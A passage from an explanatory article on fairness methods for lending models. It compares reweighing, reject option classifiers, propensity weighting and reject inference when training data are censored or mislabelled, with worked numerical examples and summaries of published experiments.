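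Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption with the example of crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

### When features decide who stays

When recorded features and group determine who is in the data, the posterior probability needs no adjustment. The two methods may adjust it anyway, because they respond to base rates or selection rates, which this kind of censoring changes.

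The earlier lender's scorecard approved advantaged applicants with a repayment probability of at least 20% and disadvantaged applicants with at least 60%. With 5,000 applicants in each group and evenly spread probabilities, the lender has 4,000 advantaged borrowers, of whom 60% repay, and 2,000 disadvantaged borrowers, of whom 80% repay. The disadvantaged group now has the higher base rate because it faced the stricter cutoff. Reweighing offsets this higher rate as if it were an advantage, which sets thresholds of 0.429 for the advantaged group and 0.667 for the disadvantaged group.

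| Method | Advantaged applicants accepted | Disadvantaged applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 50%, no correction | 50% | 50% |
| Reweighing | 57% | 33% |
| Reject option, groups swapped, θ = 0.667 | 67% | 33% |

The first row assumes that the model extrapolates correctly to scores below the old cut-offs. Reweighing creates a 24-point gap where there was none.

The reject option classifier does no harm if the developer tunes it for parity and correctly identifies which group is disadvantaged. At a 50% cut-off, the lender accepts 62.5% of past borrowers from the advantaged group and 100% of those from the disadvantaged group. Raising θ only widens this gap, so the developer leaves θ at 0.5. But if the developer misreads the gap and treats the advantaged group as the disadvantaged one, θ = 0.667 gives an acceptance rate of 83% for past borrowers in both groups, while the rates among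 applicants differ by 33 points.

Unrecorded information causes a different problem because its effect can vary within a group, and one number per group can't correct for that. In the earlier loan officer example, the harsher screening raised the recorded repayment rate for one kind of file from 70% to 90%, which multiplied the odds by 3.86. It might not have changed the odds at all for applicants whose repayment doesn't depend on family support. Dividing the whole group's odds by 3.86 would correct the first kind of file but turn a correct 70% into 38% for the second.

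### Matching the method to the bias

The reject option classifier does better than reweighing when labels are wrong but nobody is missing from the data. Suppose again that the lender keeps every file but records 60% of the disadvantaged borrowers who repaid as defaulters. Each recorded posterior probability of repayment in that group is then 40% of the true one. If the true probabilities are evenly spread, reweighing requires a true probability of 79% from disadvantaged applicants and 65% from advantaged ones. Tuning a reject option classifier for parity gives θ = 0.714 and requires 71% from both. Because the records include everyone, parity in the records is also parity among all applicants, although the standard is again too strict.

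Reweighing, by contrast, suits symmetrical selection. Favier and colleagues show that its change to the odds exactly reverses selection by group and label if the groups had equal base rates before selection and selection left the overall base rate unchanged. The trial loans meet these conditions if the lender also loses 60% of its files on advantaged borrowers who defaulted. The remaining files then contain 3,500 positives and 3,500 negatives, and reweighing gives the correct thresholds of 0.286 and 0.714.

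A reject option classifier with θ = 0.714 gives the same thresholds, so the rule can represent the right correction. But tuning θ for parity on the censored files gives θ = 0.791 instead, which accepts 60% of all disadvantaged applicants and 40% of all advantaged ones.

In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) tested how well each method handles different kinds of bias, using student records in which pass rates differed little by sex. They damaged the training data in controlled ways and tested the models on undamaged data. "Malicious selection" removed disadvantaged students who passed and advantaged students who failed. "Self-selection" removed disadvantaged students and was more likely to remove those with lower grades, as when less qualified women don't apply for a job but similarly qualified men do. The table gives their overall conclusions.

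| Bias in the training data | Reweighing | Reject option, tuned for statistical parity | Reject option, tuned for equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Helps | Restores results close to the fair baseline | Mixed |
| Malicious selection | Restores results close to the fair baseline | Adds significant unfairness | Mixed |
| Self-selection | Restores results close to the fair baseline | Adds significant unfairness | Adds significant unfairness |

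The first two rows agree with the calculations for the trial loans. The third differs from the scorecard example, in which reweighing harmed the group that faced the stricter screen, because self-selection in this experiment followed students' final grades, which also determined the label. Removing students with low grades mostly removed those who failed, so the selection was closer to selection by label than by recorded features. The reject option classifier made the results worse because it can change decisions only in favour of the disadvantaged group, and removing those students had already made that group look too good.

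Reweighing's good results under selection bias warrant some caution. Legast and colleagues found that selection did little damage to uncorrected models when the features predicted the label well, so there was little to correct. In simulations by Favier and colleagues, reweighing did worse under selection bias than they expected from their theory. They suspect that their random forest responded weakly to the weights, but Legast and colleagues also used random forests, so the choice of learner may not fully explain the result.

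## What happens in experiments that bias the training data on purpose?

A lender can't check how a classifier would have treated people who are missing from its files. Researchers can study this by starting with a complete data set, removing or mislabelling people in the training part, and testing the classifier on the part they left intact. In *On Testing and Comparing Fair classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) did this with reweighing, the reject option classifier and seven other fairness methods.

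The experiments used Census Income, COMPAS, German credit, synthetic data with 100 features, and Bank Marketing, where the task is to predict which customers will open a term deposit. The sensitive attribute was sex in Census Income and German credit, race in COMPAS, and age in Bank Marketing, where the two groups were customers up to 25 and older customers.

The biases came from Blum and Stangl's model and affected only the disadvantaged group. Sharma and colleagues varied the shares of the group's positives and negatives they kept, each from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points, giving 100 combinations. In separate tests, they relabelled 0% to 90% of the group's positives as negative. They ran every setting five times and never altered the test data.

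In 45 of the 100 combinations, deletion removes a larger share of the group's positives than of its negatives, so the group's base rate looks lower than it is. In another 45 the base rate looks higher, and in the remaining ten it stays the same. An average over all 100 therefore mixes data sets that understate the base rate with data sets that overstate it.

### Error rates and gaps

Most of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the injected bias grew, and some ended up worse on both counts than an ordinary logistic regression trained on the original data. Three methods changed little under either deletion or mislabelling: reweighing, exponentiated gradient, and the weighting method from *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, by Jiang and Nachum. Exponentiated gradient is an in-processing method that retrains a model many times with different weights, then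 picks at random among the resulting models for each decision. Jiang and Nachum's method adjusts its weights after each round of training until the model meets a fairness constraint.

Sharma's doctoral thesis, *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* (2026), gives averages over the 100 deletion settings. The first table shows error rates for logistic regression on the test data, in percent. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the settings, so a small number means the result hardly depended on who was missing.

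| Data set | No correction | Reweighing | Reject option | Exponentiated gradient | Jiang and Nachum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 15.6 ± 0.3 | 16.0 ± 0.1 | 19.9 ± 0.8 | 16.6 ± 0.2 | 15.6 ± 0.1 |
| COMPAS | 32.4 ± 1.1 | 32.7 ± 0.6 | 41.5 ± 1.9 | 33.3 ± 0.9 | 39.0 ± 1.4 |
| German credit | 23.5 ± 1.2 | 23.4 ± 0.6 | 31.2 ± 3.1 | 23.9 ± 0.8 | 23.6 ± 0.8 |
| Bank Marketing | 11.6 ± 0.0 | 11.6 ± 0.0 | 39.4 ± 12.6 | 11.7 ± 0.1 | 11.6 ± 0.0 |
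| Synthetic | 7.5 ± 0.9 | 7.7 ± 0.6 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 7.6 ± 0.3 | 7.5 ± 0.6 |

The second table shows the gap in true positive rates between the groups, in percentage points. The thesis reports absolute values, so a gap in favour of the disadvantaged group looks the same as a gap against it.

| Data set | No correction | Reweighing | Reject option | Exponentiated gradient | Jiang and Nachum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
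| Census Income | 13.4 ± 11.1 | 10.9 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 1.6 ± 0.8 | 1.9 ± 1.1 |
| COMPAS | 12.6 ± 2.4 | 12.3 ± 3.7 | 3.8 ± 1.9 | 2.9 ± 2.2 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| German credit | 10.3 ± 11.0 | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 9.8 ± 5.1 | 2.7 ± 1.4 | 2.3 ± 1.1 |
| Bank Marketing | 12.0 ± 5.0 | 8.8 ± 1.1 | 11.8 ± 4.0 | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 3.9 ± 3.1 |
| Synthetic | 20.6 ± 10.7 | 12.2 ± 3.3 | 16.8 ± 4.3 | 2.9 ± 1.1 | 8.6 ± 7.9 |

On Census Income and COMPAS, the reject option classifier left much smaller gaps in true positive rates than reweighing did, and the gaps varied about as much. But it made 4 more errors per 100 people on Census Income and 9 more on COMPAS. On Bank Marketing, it hardly reduced the gap, and its error rate varied widely and was more than three times that of the uncorrected model.

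The software is probably part of the reason. Sharma and colleagues used the AIF360 version, which picks the thresholds with the highest balanced accuracy. When positives are rare, as in Bank Marketing, this can lead to many more positive decisions and many more errors. AIF360's equalized odds post-processing, which also adjusts a finished model's decisions, performed poorly on the same data, with an average error rate of 22.7%. Rare positives don't explain the result on COMPAS, where the two classes are nearly equal in size. Exponentiated gradient reached a slightly smaller gap there with 8 fewer errors per 100 people.

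The choice of fairness measure seems to have mattered too. On Census Income, the reject option classifier's statistical parity difference averaged 19.2 points, more than the uncorrected model's 17.1, although its gap in true positive rates was only 2.7. A search for statistical parity is very unlikely to have produced this combination, so the search probably used a measure based on error rates. We can therefore infer little from these figures about a reject option classifier that a developer tunes for statistical parity by raising θ.

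Results with a linear support vector machine, another common classifier, were mostly similar. The main exception for reweighing was the German credit dataset, where its statistical parity difference rose from 4.3 to 7.1 points and varied more between settings.

Some of the other figures may reflect problems with the software or its settings. The prejudice remover misclassified 65.4% of the people in COMPAS, which is worse than guessing. Reversing all its decisions would lower the error rate to 34.6%, close to that of the better methods, so the program may have swapped the two labels.

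### Stable but unfair

A method is stable in these experiments if its results change little when the bias in the training data changes, so a stable method can still leave a large gap between groups. On COMPAS, reweighing's statistical parity difference averaged 19.8 points, compared with 20.6 for no correction and 7.0 for exponentiated gradient. Reweighing's gap also varied more than the uncorrected model's, and only its error rate varied less.

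Measured by true positive rates, the other two stable methods were fairer than reweighing on every data set except German credit. Sharma and colleagues had set both to aim for equalized odds, which gave them an advantage on this measure. Results on statistical parity were mixed. Reweighing had the smallest average difference of the three on Census Income (10.1 points) and the synthetic data (24.1 points), but the largest on COMPAS and Bank Marketing.

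Grid search is a deterministic method related to exponentiated gradient. It picks a single model, whereas exponentiated gradient chooses among several at random. On COMPAS, grid search's statistical parity difference averaged 19.4 points with a standard deviation of 10.7, compared with 2.5 for exponentiated gradient. Sharma suggests that random choice may help when the training data are biased, but has no theoretical explanation for exponentiated gradient's stability.

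The uncorrected logistic regression was also relatively stable, and often fairer than many of the fairness methods. Its error rate is a poor guide to changes in fairness. On Census Income, the error rate varied by only 0.3 points across the 100 settings, while the gap in true positive rates varied by 11.1 points. High-earning women make up about 3.5% of that data set, so misclassifying all of them would add at most about 3.5 points to the error rate.

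### The stability theorem

Sharma and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the stability of reweighing. Suppose a fraction β of one combination of group and label survives in the training data, and everyone else stays. Let α be the share of the original data in the smallest combination of group and label, divided by the share in the largest. Given enough training data, their theorem guarantees that

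error of the reweighed classifier ≤ (16/α³) × error of the best classifier + ε

where both errors refer to the original population and ε is as small as the developer likes. The constant 16/α³ does not depend on β, so the guarantee holds even if almost the whole combination is missing.

The constant is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. In the version of Census Income that Kamiran and Calders used, the smallest combination of sex and income is high-earning women, with about 1,730 people, and the largest is low-earning men, with about 22,800. So α is about 0.076, and 16/α³ is about 36,500.

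If the best classifier is wrong about 15% of people, the theorem's upper bound on the error rate is about 5,500, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only if the best classifier makes fewer than one error in 36,500 cases. Even if all four combinations were the same size, the constant would be 16, and the best classifier's error rate would have to be below 6.25% for the bound to be informative. In the experiments, the reweighed model's error rate on Census Income averaged 16.0% and barely changed.

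The condition about enough data is just as demanding. The theorem requires at least

128 × ln(2/δ) / (α⁶β²ε²)

training records to hold with probability 1 − δ. With 10% of the high-earning women remaining, a margin ε of 10 points and a probability of 95%, this comes to about 25 trillion records. Real learners would need even more, because the formula makes no allowance for how many classifiers a learner can choose from. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the sampling error of a single classifier fixed in advance. A learner that picks the best of many classifiers on the training data can overfit, and a bound for it normally includes a term for the size or flexibility of the set.

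The bound is loose largely because the proof replaces every quantity with its worst possible value. With the actual shares in Census Income and unlimited data, the same argument gives a much smaller constant. If 90% of the high-earning women are missing, reweighing gives each combination of sex and income a total weight between 0.73 and 1.85 times its original share. The constant is the ratio of these two numbers, about 2.5. If the best possible error is 15%, the bound guarantees an error of at most 38%. That limit is meaningful, but it is still higher than the 24% error from predicting a low income for everybody.

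### Why reweighing barely moves

The central step of the proof explains the stability. Because the deletion is random within each combination of group and label, the high-earning women who remain have the same mix of features as those deleted. Reweighing then gives each combination a total weight equal to the group's share times the label's share in the biased data. The number of missing women therefore affects the model only by changing the overall shares of women and of high earners.

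This leads to thresholds on the true probability of a high income for an ideal learner that receives each person's sex as an input. The table compares these thresholds with those of an uncorrected model.

| Missing from the training data | Reweighing, women | Reweighing, men | No correction, women | No correction, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28% | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% of high-earning women | 31% | 62% | 91% | 50% |
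| 90% of low-earning women | 20% | 47% | 9% | 50% |

Deleting nine tenths of the high-earning women raises the uncorrected model's threshold for women from 50% to 91%, but shifts reweighing's thresholds by only 3 or 4 percentage points. Deleting low-earning women affects reweighing more, because they make up almost 30% of the data and removing them raises the overall share of high earners. In both cases the two groups' thresholds move in the same direction.

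The same calculation shows why reweighing's stable results don't mean that it has undone the effect of missing records. With no records missing, the most accurate threshold on these labels is 50% for both sexes, but reweighing uses 28% and 58%. It ends up near those two values whatever happened to the women's records, because it always equalises the two groups' base rates, whether or not they really differ.

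Sharma and colleagues also prove that a different set of weights recovers the most accurate fair classifier for the original population, but those weights depend on β, which a developer rarely knows.

### A sandbox for testing fairness methods

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, built a software tool for this kind of experiment. The user supplies or generates a data set, which the tool treats as unbiased. The tool splits the data, biases only the training part, trains a model with and without a fairness method, and tests both versions on biased and clean data. The user can add several biases at once, such as missing people and inaccurate features.

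One of their examples shows how much the choice of test data matters. They deleted members of one group from the training data, then applied a pre-processing method that removes the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the other features. The method seemed to raise accuracy as the bias grew when they tested it on the biased data, but accuracy did not improve significantly on the clean data. A developer who had only the biased data would have wrongly concluded that the method was helping.

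They also tested Blum and Stangl's theory, which assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, even fairly simple regression models needed considerable training data before an equalized odds constraint could undo the loss of positives. With smaller data sets and little or moderate loss, the constrained model came no closer to the best classifier than an unconstrained one. The constraint also worked poorly against the other kinds of bias they tried. When the groups' base rates differ or one group's labels contain more errors, the best classifier may not satisfy equalized odds in the training data, in which case more data can't help.

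The tool takes its fairness methods from the Fairlearn library and includes neither reweighing nor the reject option classifier, though Akpinar and colleagues plan to add AIF360. Their results are still relevant because the calculations for the trial loans also assumed unlimited data, and so left out the effect of limited data. If 60 of 100 disadvantaged borrowers who repaid are missing, any correction has to rely on the 40 who remain.

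Akpinar and colleagues strongly recommend using the tool only with synthetic data unless the user thoroughly understands the biases in a real data set. The same caution applies to the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, because their test data are unaltered but not necessarily unbiased. A method that returns the model to its state before the bias was injected also restores whatever unfairness the original records contained.

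### Two Dutch censuses

Kamiran and colleagues did not need to inject bias when they tested on the Dutch censuses, because the gap between men and women was already much larger in the 1971 training data than in the 2001 test data. They removed features such as occupation and current economic activity to make the two censuses comparable. The 1971 census has records on 99,772 people. The paper reports the gap in the 2001 labels as 28.23 points in one place and 24.23 in another.

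Kamiran and colleagues had predicted that a method that reduces discrimination would do better on less discriminatory labels. Accuracy did rise with θ at first, but it declined once the gap in the predictions was below about 20 points. They attribute the decline to the discrimination that remained in the 2001 data.

Much the same pattern follows from simple arithmetic, without any assumption about discrimination. A group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. With two groups of equal size, the overall error rate is therefore at least half the difference between the gap in the predictions and the gap in the labels. If the gap in the 2001 labels was 28 points, a classifier that reproduced the 1971 gap of 58.66 points would be wrong about at least 15% of people, and one that selected both groups at the same rate would be wrong about at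 least 14%. This minimum is zero when the two gaps match, so accuracy is likely to peak near that point.

The test shows that the reject option classifier can adapt an old model to a population with a smaller gap, without retraining. But the developer has to know roughly how large the new gap is. At θ = 0.5 the classifier keeps the model's original gap, and a θ chosen for parity is well past the most accurate setting.

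In a master's thesis on the same problem, Vegter varied the bias in both the training and test data for credit card defaults in Taiwan, and also compared Dutch census data from two periods. The fairness methods tested were tuned to the amount of bias in their training data and could not adjust when the test data had a different amount. Massaging and reweighing did best with XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

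This is compatible with the stability that Sharma and colleagues found, because the experiments tested different things. Sharma and colleagues changed the training data and kept the test data fixed, so a method was stable if its decisions didn't depend much on who was missing from the training data. Vegter also changed the test data. A trained model has no information about how biased the labels in its test data are, so a rule that suits one set of labels will be too strong or too weak for another.

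### Errors in recorded group membership

Both methods also depend on knowing who belongs to which group, and records can be wrong about this. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023), by Avijit Ghosh, Pablo Kvitca and Christo Wilson, tested fairness methods on data with errors in the sensitive attribute. According to Sharma and colleagues, reweighing and exponentiated gradient were stable in those tests too.

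As with missing people, the method can be stable without fully correcting the gap. Suppose an employer has records on 100 men and 100 women, and 80% of the men and 40% of the women have a positive label. If the records give the wrong sex for a random 20% of each group, 72% of the people recorded as men and 48% of those recorded as women have a positive label. The recorded gap is then 24 percentage points instead of 40.

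Reweighing closes the recorded gap completely, but the weighted data would still have a gap of about 28 points if the employer measured it using everyone's actual sex. An ideal learner's thresholds would be 38% for people recorded as women and 63% for people recorded as men, instead of 31% and 73% with correct records. Errors in the sensitive attribute weaken reweighing's correction, and the employer can't detect this from the recorded data.

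The errors also directly affect the reject option classifier's individual decisions, because it uses each applicant's recorded group. It would refuse one in five women in the critical region because the records list them as men, and accept one in five men there for the opposite reason.

### What random deletion leaves out

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model of bias can't address the causes of the different biases in real data. Their main simplification is to delete people at random within each combination of group and label. A lender that uses a scorecard refuses applicants with low scores, so the people it loses who would have repaid aren't a random sample.

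This breaks the step in the proof that explains why reweighing is stable. In the earlier lender example, the scorecard approved disadvantaged applicants only if their repayment probability was at least 60%, and true probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A new classifier with a 50% cut-off wrongly rejects 25% of all disadvantaged applicants who would repay. It rejects none of the past disadvantaged borrowers who repaid, because everyone below 60% is missing from that group. No weight on the combination as a whole can correct this, because an error rate of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

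The experiments therefore favour reweighing in one respect, because they censor records at the same rate for everyone with the same group and label, which is the kind of censoring its weights are best suited to. They also leave the advantaged group's records intact, whereas a real lender refuses people in both groups.

Kallus and Zhou selected credit card holders by income, a recorded feature, but tested neither reweighing nor the reject option classifier. Legast and colleagues tested both methods, but their self-selection depended on final grades instead of recorded features. None of these studies measured how either method performs when a scorecard determines who is in the data, so they do not test the prediction from the earlier calculation, in which reweighing created a 24-point gap among applicants.

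## What can be done when the training data are known to be censored?

### Propensity weighting

If past borrowers are an unrepresentative sample of applicants, a lender can let each borrower stand for several applicants of the same kind. Where it approved one in five applicants, each borrower gets a weight of 5. This is propensity weighting. Kallus and Zhou define the weight for someone with features x in group s as

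w(x, s) = P(T = 1 | x, s) / P(Z = 1 | x, s)

As before, T = 1 marks the target population and Z = 1 the training data. If the target population is all applicants, the numerator is 1 and the weight is one divided by the chance of approval. Their Proposition 6 then gives each group's true positive rate in the target population as

(total weight of people with a positive label whom the classifier accepts) / (total weight of all people with a positive label)

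Both totals use only the training data. The same formula with negative labels gives the false positive rate.

For example, suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, half with high incomes and half with low ones. In both groups, 80% of high-income and 40% of low-income applicants would repay. The lender approved 80% of high-income applicants in both groups, but 60% of low-income applicants in the advantaged group and only 20% in the disadvantaged group.

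| Group and income | Borrowers | Repaid | Weight | Weighted number who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, high | 400 | 320 | 1.25 | 400 |
| Advantaged, low | 300 | 120 | 1.67 | 200 |
| Disadvantaged, high | 400 | 320 | 1.25 | 400 |
| Disadvantaged, low | 100 | 40 | 5 | 200 |

A new classifier accepts everyone with a high income and nobody else. Among borrowers, its true positive rate is 320/440 = 73% for the advantaged group and 320/360 = 89% for the disadvantaged group. The weighted rate is 400/600 = 67% for both groups, the correct figure for all applicants, so the 16-point gap among borrowers comes entirely from the lender's past approvals.

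The method works because borrowers and applicants with the same income and group repay at the same rate. This holds if approval depended only on recorded features and group. In Kallus and Zhou's example of how this can fail, some applicants take a loan elsewhere, and those with better offers may also be more creditworthy. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) describe two more ways in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Staff may overrule the scorecard for reasons missing from the file, or the lender may no longer be allowed to use a feature its old scorecard relied on.

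### Where the weights come from

If the lender has kept every application, it can estimate the weights from its own files. It fits a model, such as a logistic regression, that uses an applicant's features and group to predict the probability that the applicant's outcome is known. The weight is 1 divided by that probability.

This requires the same information about approved and refused applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) lists several differences between the two public files of the American lender LendingClub. The file of issued loans gives a credit score as the midpoint of an interval and a loan amount that staff may have reduced, while the file of refusals gives a single score and the amount requested. A model that predicts approval from these files could learn differences in record-keeping instead of the lender's criteria.

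If the lender kept only its borrowers' files, it also needs a sample of the target population, which can be unlabeled. The weight is then the share of people with given features in the sample divided by their share among borrowers. In the example, low-income people make up 50% of disadvantaged applicants and 20% of disadvantaged borrowers, so their weight is 50/20 = 2.5. The weight for high-income people is 50/80 = 0.625. Both weights are half their earlier values, but the group's true positive rate is the same because a factor common to the whole group cancels out.

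Kallus and Zhou used such a sample in their stop-and-frisk study, taking race and precinct from census data, and capped the weights at 10. A lender faces a further difficulty because a census describes residents rather than its loan applicants.

### People with almost no chance of selection

Large weights make an estimate depend on a few people. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 500 disadvantaged borrowers in the example have an effective sample size of 1,000²/3,125 = 320.

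Real credit data can be much worse. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examined a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit. It accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. The largest weight was 307, and the effective sample size was 342. Dropping new customers raised the effective sample size to about 1,950, but the missing outcomes of those 3,872 people matter most.

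Weighting can't represent applicants who had no chance of getting a loan. LendingClub funded about 12% of 1.84 million applications in 2014. The lowest credit score among funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had a lower score, so no borrower can be weighted to represent those applicants.

### Fitting the two methods to the target population

Reweighing and propensity weighting correct different problems. Reweighing gives everyone with the same group and label the same weight, so it can't correct for the low-income borrowers missing from a group. Propensity weights vary with features but not with the label, and they preserve any real difference in base rates.

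A developer can use both propensity weights and reweighing, but the order matters. The propensity weights come first, and the shares of group and label in reweighing's formula are then calculated from the weighted data. In the example, both groups have a weighted base rate of 60%, so all four reweighing weights are 1 and reweighing changes nothing. The unweighted borrowers repaid at rates of 63% in the advantaged group and 72% in the disadvantaged group, so reweighing based on their data would treat the disadvantaged group as the favoured one. For an ideal learner, it would raise that group's threshold to 56% and lower the other group's to 46%. Multiplying these weights by the propensity weights afterwards doesn't correct the error, because the weighted base rates would then be 64% and 54%.

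If files went missing according to group and label, as with the trial loans, weights based on features don't help. The lender needs the true number of people in each of the four combinations of group and label, perhaps from its accounts. Dividing each true number by the number of surviving files in that combination gives weights that restore the original population. The developer can then apply reweighing if the base rates should be equal.

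For the reject option classifier, the important choice is the sample used to set θ. To tune for statistical parity, the lender should count decisions on all applications. If it has only borrowers' files, it can compare weighted selection rates instead. To tune for equal opportunity, the lender needs the weighted true positive rates.

### Reject inference

Credit scorers have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports continuing disagreement over whether the practice produces moderate improvements or helps only by luck.

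Most studies can't settle this because they test on accepted applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues instead used a test set of 1,967 loans that Monedo, an online lender, approved at random in Spain. Of these, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the loans approved in the usual way. The table shows how several training methods performed on the random sample. A higher AUC means a better ranking of customers, and the last column averages over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

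| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all of them as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by a cut-off on predicted risk | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Label them in proportion to the assumed risk in each score band (parceling) | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Model approval and repayment together (two-step Heckman) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
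| Propensity weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label a small, selected set (bias-aware self-learning) | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad did by far the most damage, and it also passes on past prejudice, as in the loan officer example. Most of the other methods barely improved on ignoring refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, which labels only some refused applicants because wrong guesses add noise, performed best.

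Correcting the evaluation of a model mattered more than correcting its training. The AUC measured on accepted applicants was off by about 0.12, and propensity weighting did no better, with an error of 0.13. Averaging over many possible sets of labels for the refused applicants, drawn from prior estimates of their risk, cut the error to 0.01. For an average loan of $375, with half of the debt lost on default, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training adds $2.97 of profit per loan, while using the better evaluation to choose the acceptance rate adds $29.27. Choosing θ is similar to choosing the acceptance rate, although the study did not measure gaps between groups.

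For fairness, errors in the filled-in labels matter most when they differ by group. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the effect on equal opportunity:

measured true positive rate = true rate × (1 − r × e / q)

Here r is the share of the group that the classifier refuses, e is the average overestimate of repayment among those people, and q is the group's base rate after filling in the labels. In the earlier example, the classifier refuses 500 disadvantaged applicants, 200 of whom would repay. If the lender assumes that only 100 would, the measured rate is 400/500 = 80% instead of 67%. Underestimating how many refused applicants would repay therefore makes the classifier look fairer to them than it is.

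Newer methods are designed to limit such errors. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, object to blind extrapolation from accepted to refused clients and use outlier detection to decide which refused clients to label. They test this approach on a large data set and find a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference.

In *Deep Heckman for Loan Evaluation*, Cong, Guo and colleagues develop a deep-learning version of the Heckman approach to handle unrecorded influences on approval. They report significantly better predictions than benchmark methods on peer-to-peer loans. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, a standard Heckman model beat self-learning only when staff overruled more than about a fifth of the scorecard's decisions, and did badly when approval depended only on recorded features.

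### Accepting some applicants at random

Random acceptance provides outcomes for the kinds of people a lender normally refuses. It also removes the problem of unrecorded information, because an interviewer's impressions can't affect a random choice. The lender sets the acceptance probabilities, so it knows the correct weights.

The main drawback of lending at random is the cost. If 66% of the loans are bad and the terms are those Kozodoi and colleagues assume, including 17.33% interest, a lender would lose about $80 per random loan, or roughly $158,000 on 1,967 loans. It can reduce this cost by giving applicants it would otherwise refuse a small chance of approval, with a higher chance for those near the cut-off, but smaller chances mean larger weights.

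Even a sample of this size gives only a rough measure of fairness. About 670 of the 1,967 borrowers repaid. If a fifth of those belonged to the disadvantaged group and the true positive rates were around 70%, the gap between the two groups' rates would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

A lender can also gather outcomes continuously. Valdrighi and colleagues trained a decision-making algorithm that fills in missing labels and includes an incentive to explore by accepting some people to learn about them. In partly simulated environments, its fairness and performance were comparable to those of an algorithm with access to every true label.

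### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Past decisions sometimes contain a natural experiment. Suppose a lender assigns applications to two loan officers at random. The strict officer approves 40 of 100 applicants, and 36 repay. The lenient officer approves 60 of 100, and 48 repay. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the 20 extra borrowers account for the 12 extra repayments, so about 60% of applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve repay their loans.

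*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) used nearly random assignment of this kind at a British high-cost lender to estimate the profit on borderline applicants. It found bias against immigrants and older people when it measured long-run profit, but not when it used the short-run measure the firm used to judge its loan examiners.

This approach provides no information about people whom even the most lenient officer refuses. In the example, 40 outcomes remain unknown, so the base rate among all applicants lies between 48% and 88%. With the strict officer's records alone, the range would be 36% to 96%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the differences between decision-makers formally. It derives conditions for recovering the missing information exactly, and bounds for when that isn't possible. An earlier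 approach assumed a negative outcome whenever decision-makers consistently refused someone, which would preserve any prejudice they shared.

### Bounds when unrecorded information mattered

Without random acceptance or varied decision-makers, a lender might look for a "shadow variable", a feature that predicts repayment but had no direct effect on approval. Bücker found no usable one among the 13 features in the German data or the six in LendingClub's. An earlier analysis of the German data, co-written by Bücker, had used months at the current address as the shadow variable. That feature had no detectable effect on approval, but it hardly predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. Bücker proves that a scorecard built to predict repayment as well as possible uses every feature that helps, so a lack of usable shadow variables is to be expected.

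The alternative is to assume a limit on how much the unrecorded information mattered. Bücker assumed that, among applicants with identical files, those who would repay were at most 1.65 times as likely to be approved as those who wouldn't. In the ordinary analysis, nine scorecard coefficients for existing customers were statistically significant. Of these, only the coefficient for the worst credit-bureau class still had a clear sign at the 95% confidence level under Bücker's assumption.

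*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives bounds on a model's performance under several such assumptions. To find replacements for inefficient algorithms, Liu and colleagues fill in every missing label with the existing algorithm's decision. This makes the existing algorithm look as accurate as possible, so any improvement a replacement still shows is certain. The data must still include some repayments and some defaults for every kind of applicant.

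An audit of statistical parity doesn't require any of these bounds.

### A worked audit

Suppose a lender has kept all 10,000 of last year's applications, with the same fields for everyone, and has trained a new model on the borrowers. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the model gives only four scores and that they are correct repayment probabilities.

| Score | Advantaged applicants | Approved last year | Disadvantaged applicants | Approved last year |
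|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,400 | 95% | 300 | 90% |
| 65% | 1,600 | 80% | 400 | 60% |
| 40% | 2,400 | 40% | 300 | 10% |
| 15% | 1,600 | 5% | 1,000 | 2% |

The lender first runs the model on everyone who applied, not just the 4,600 advantaged and 560 disadvantaged borrowers, and counts the acceptances.

| People counted | Rule | Advantaged accepted | Disadvantaged accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
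| Past borrowers | 50% cut-off | 77% | 91% | −14 points |
| All applicants | 50% cut-off | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| All applicants | Reject option, θ = 0.60 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

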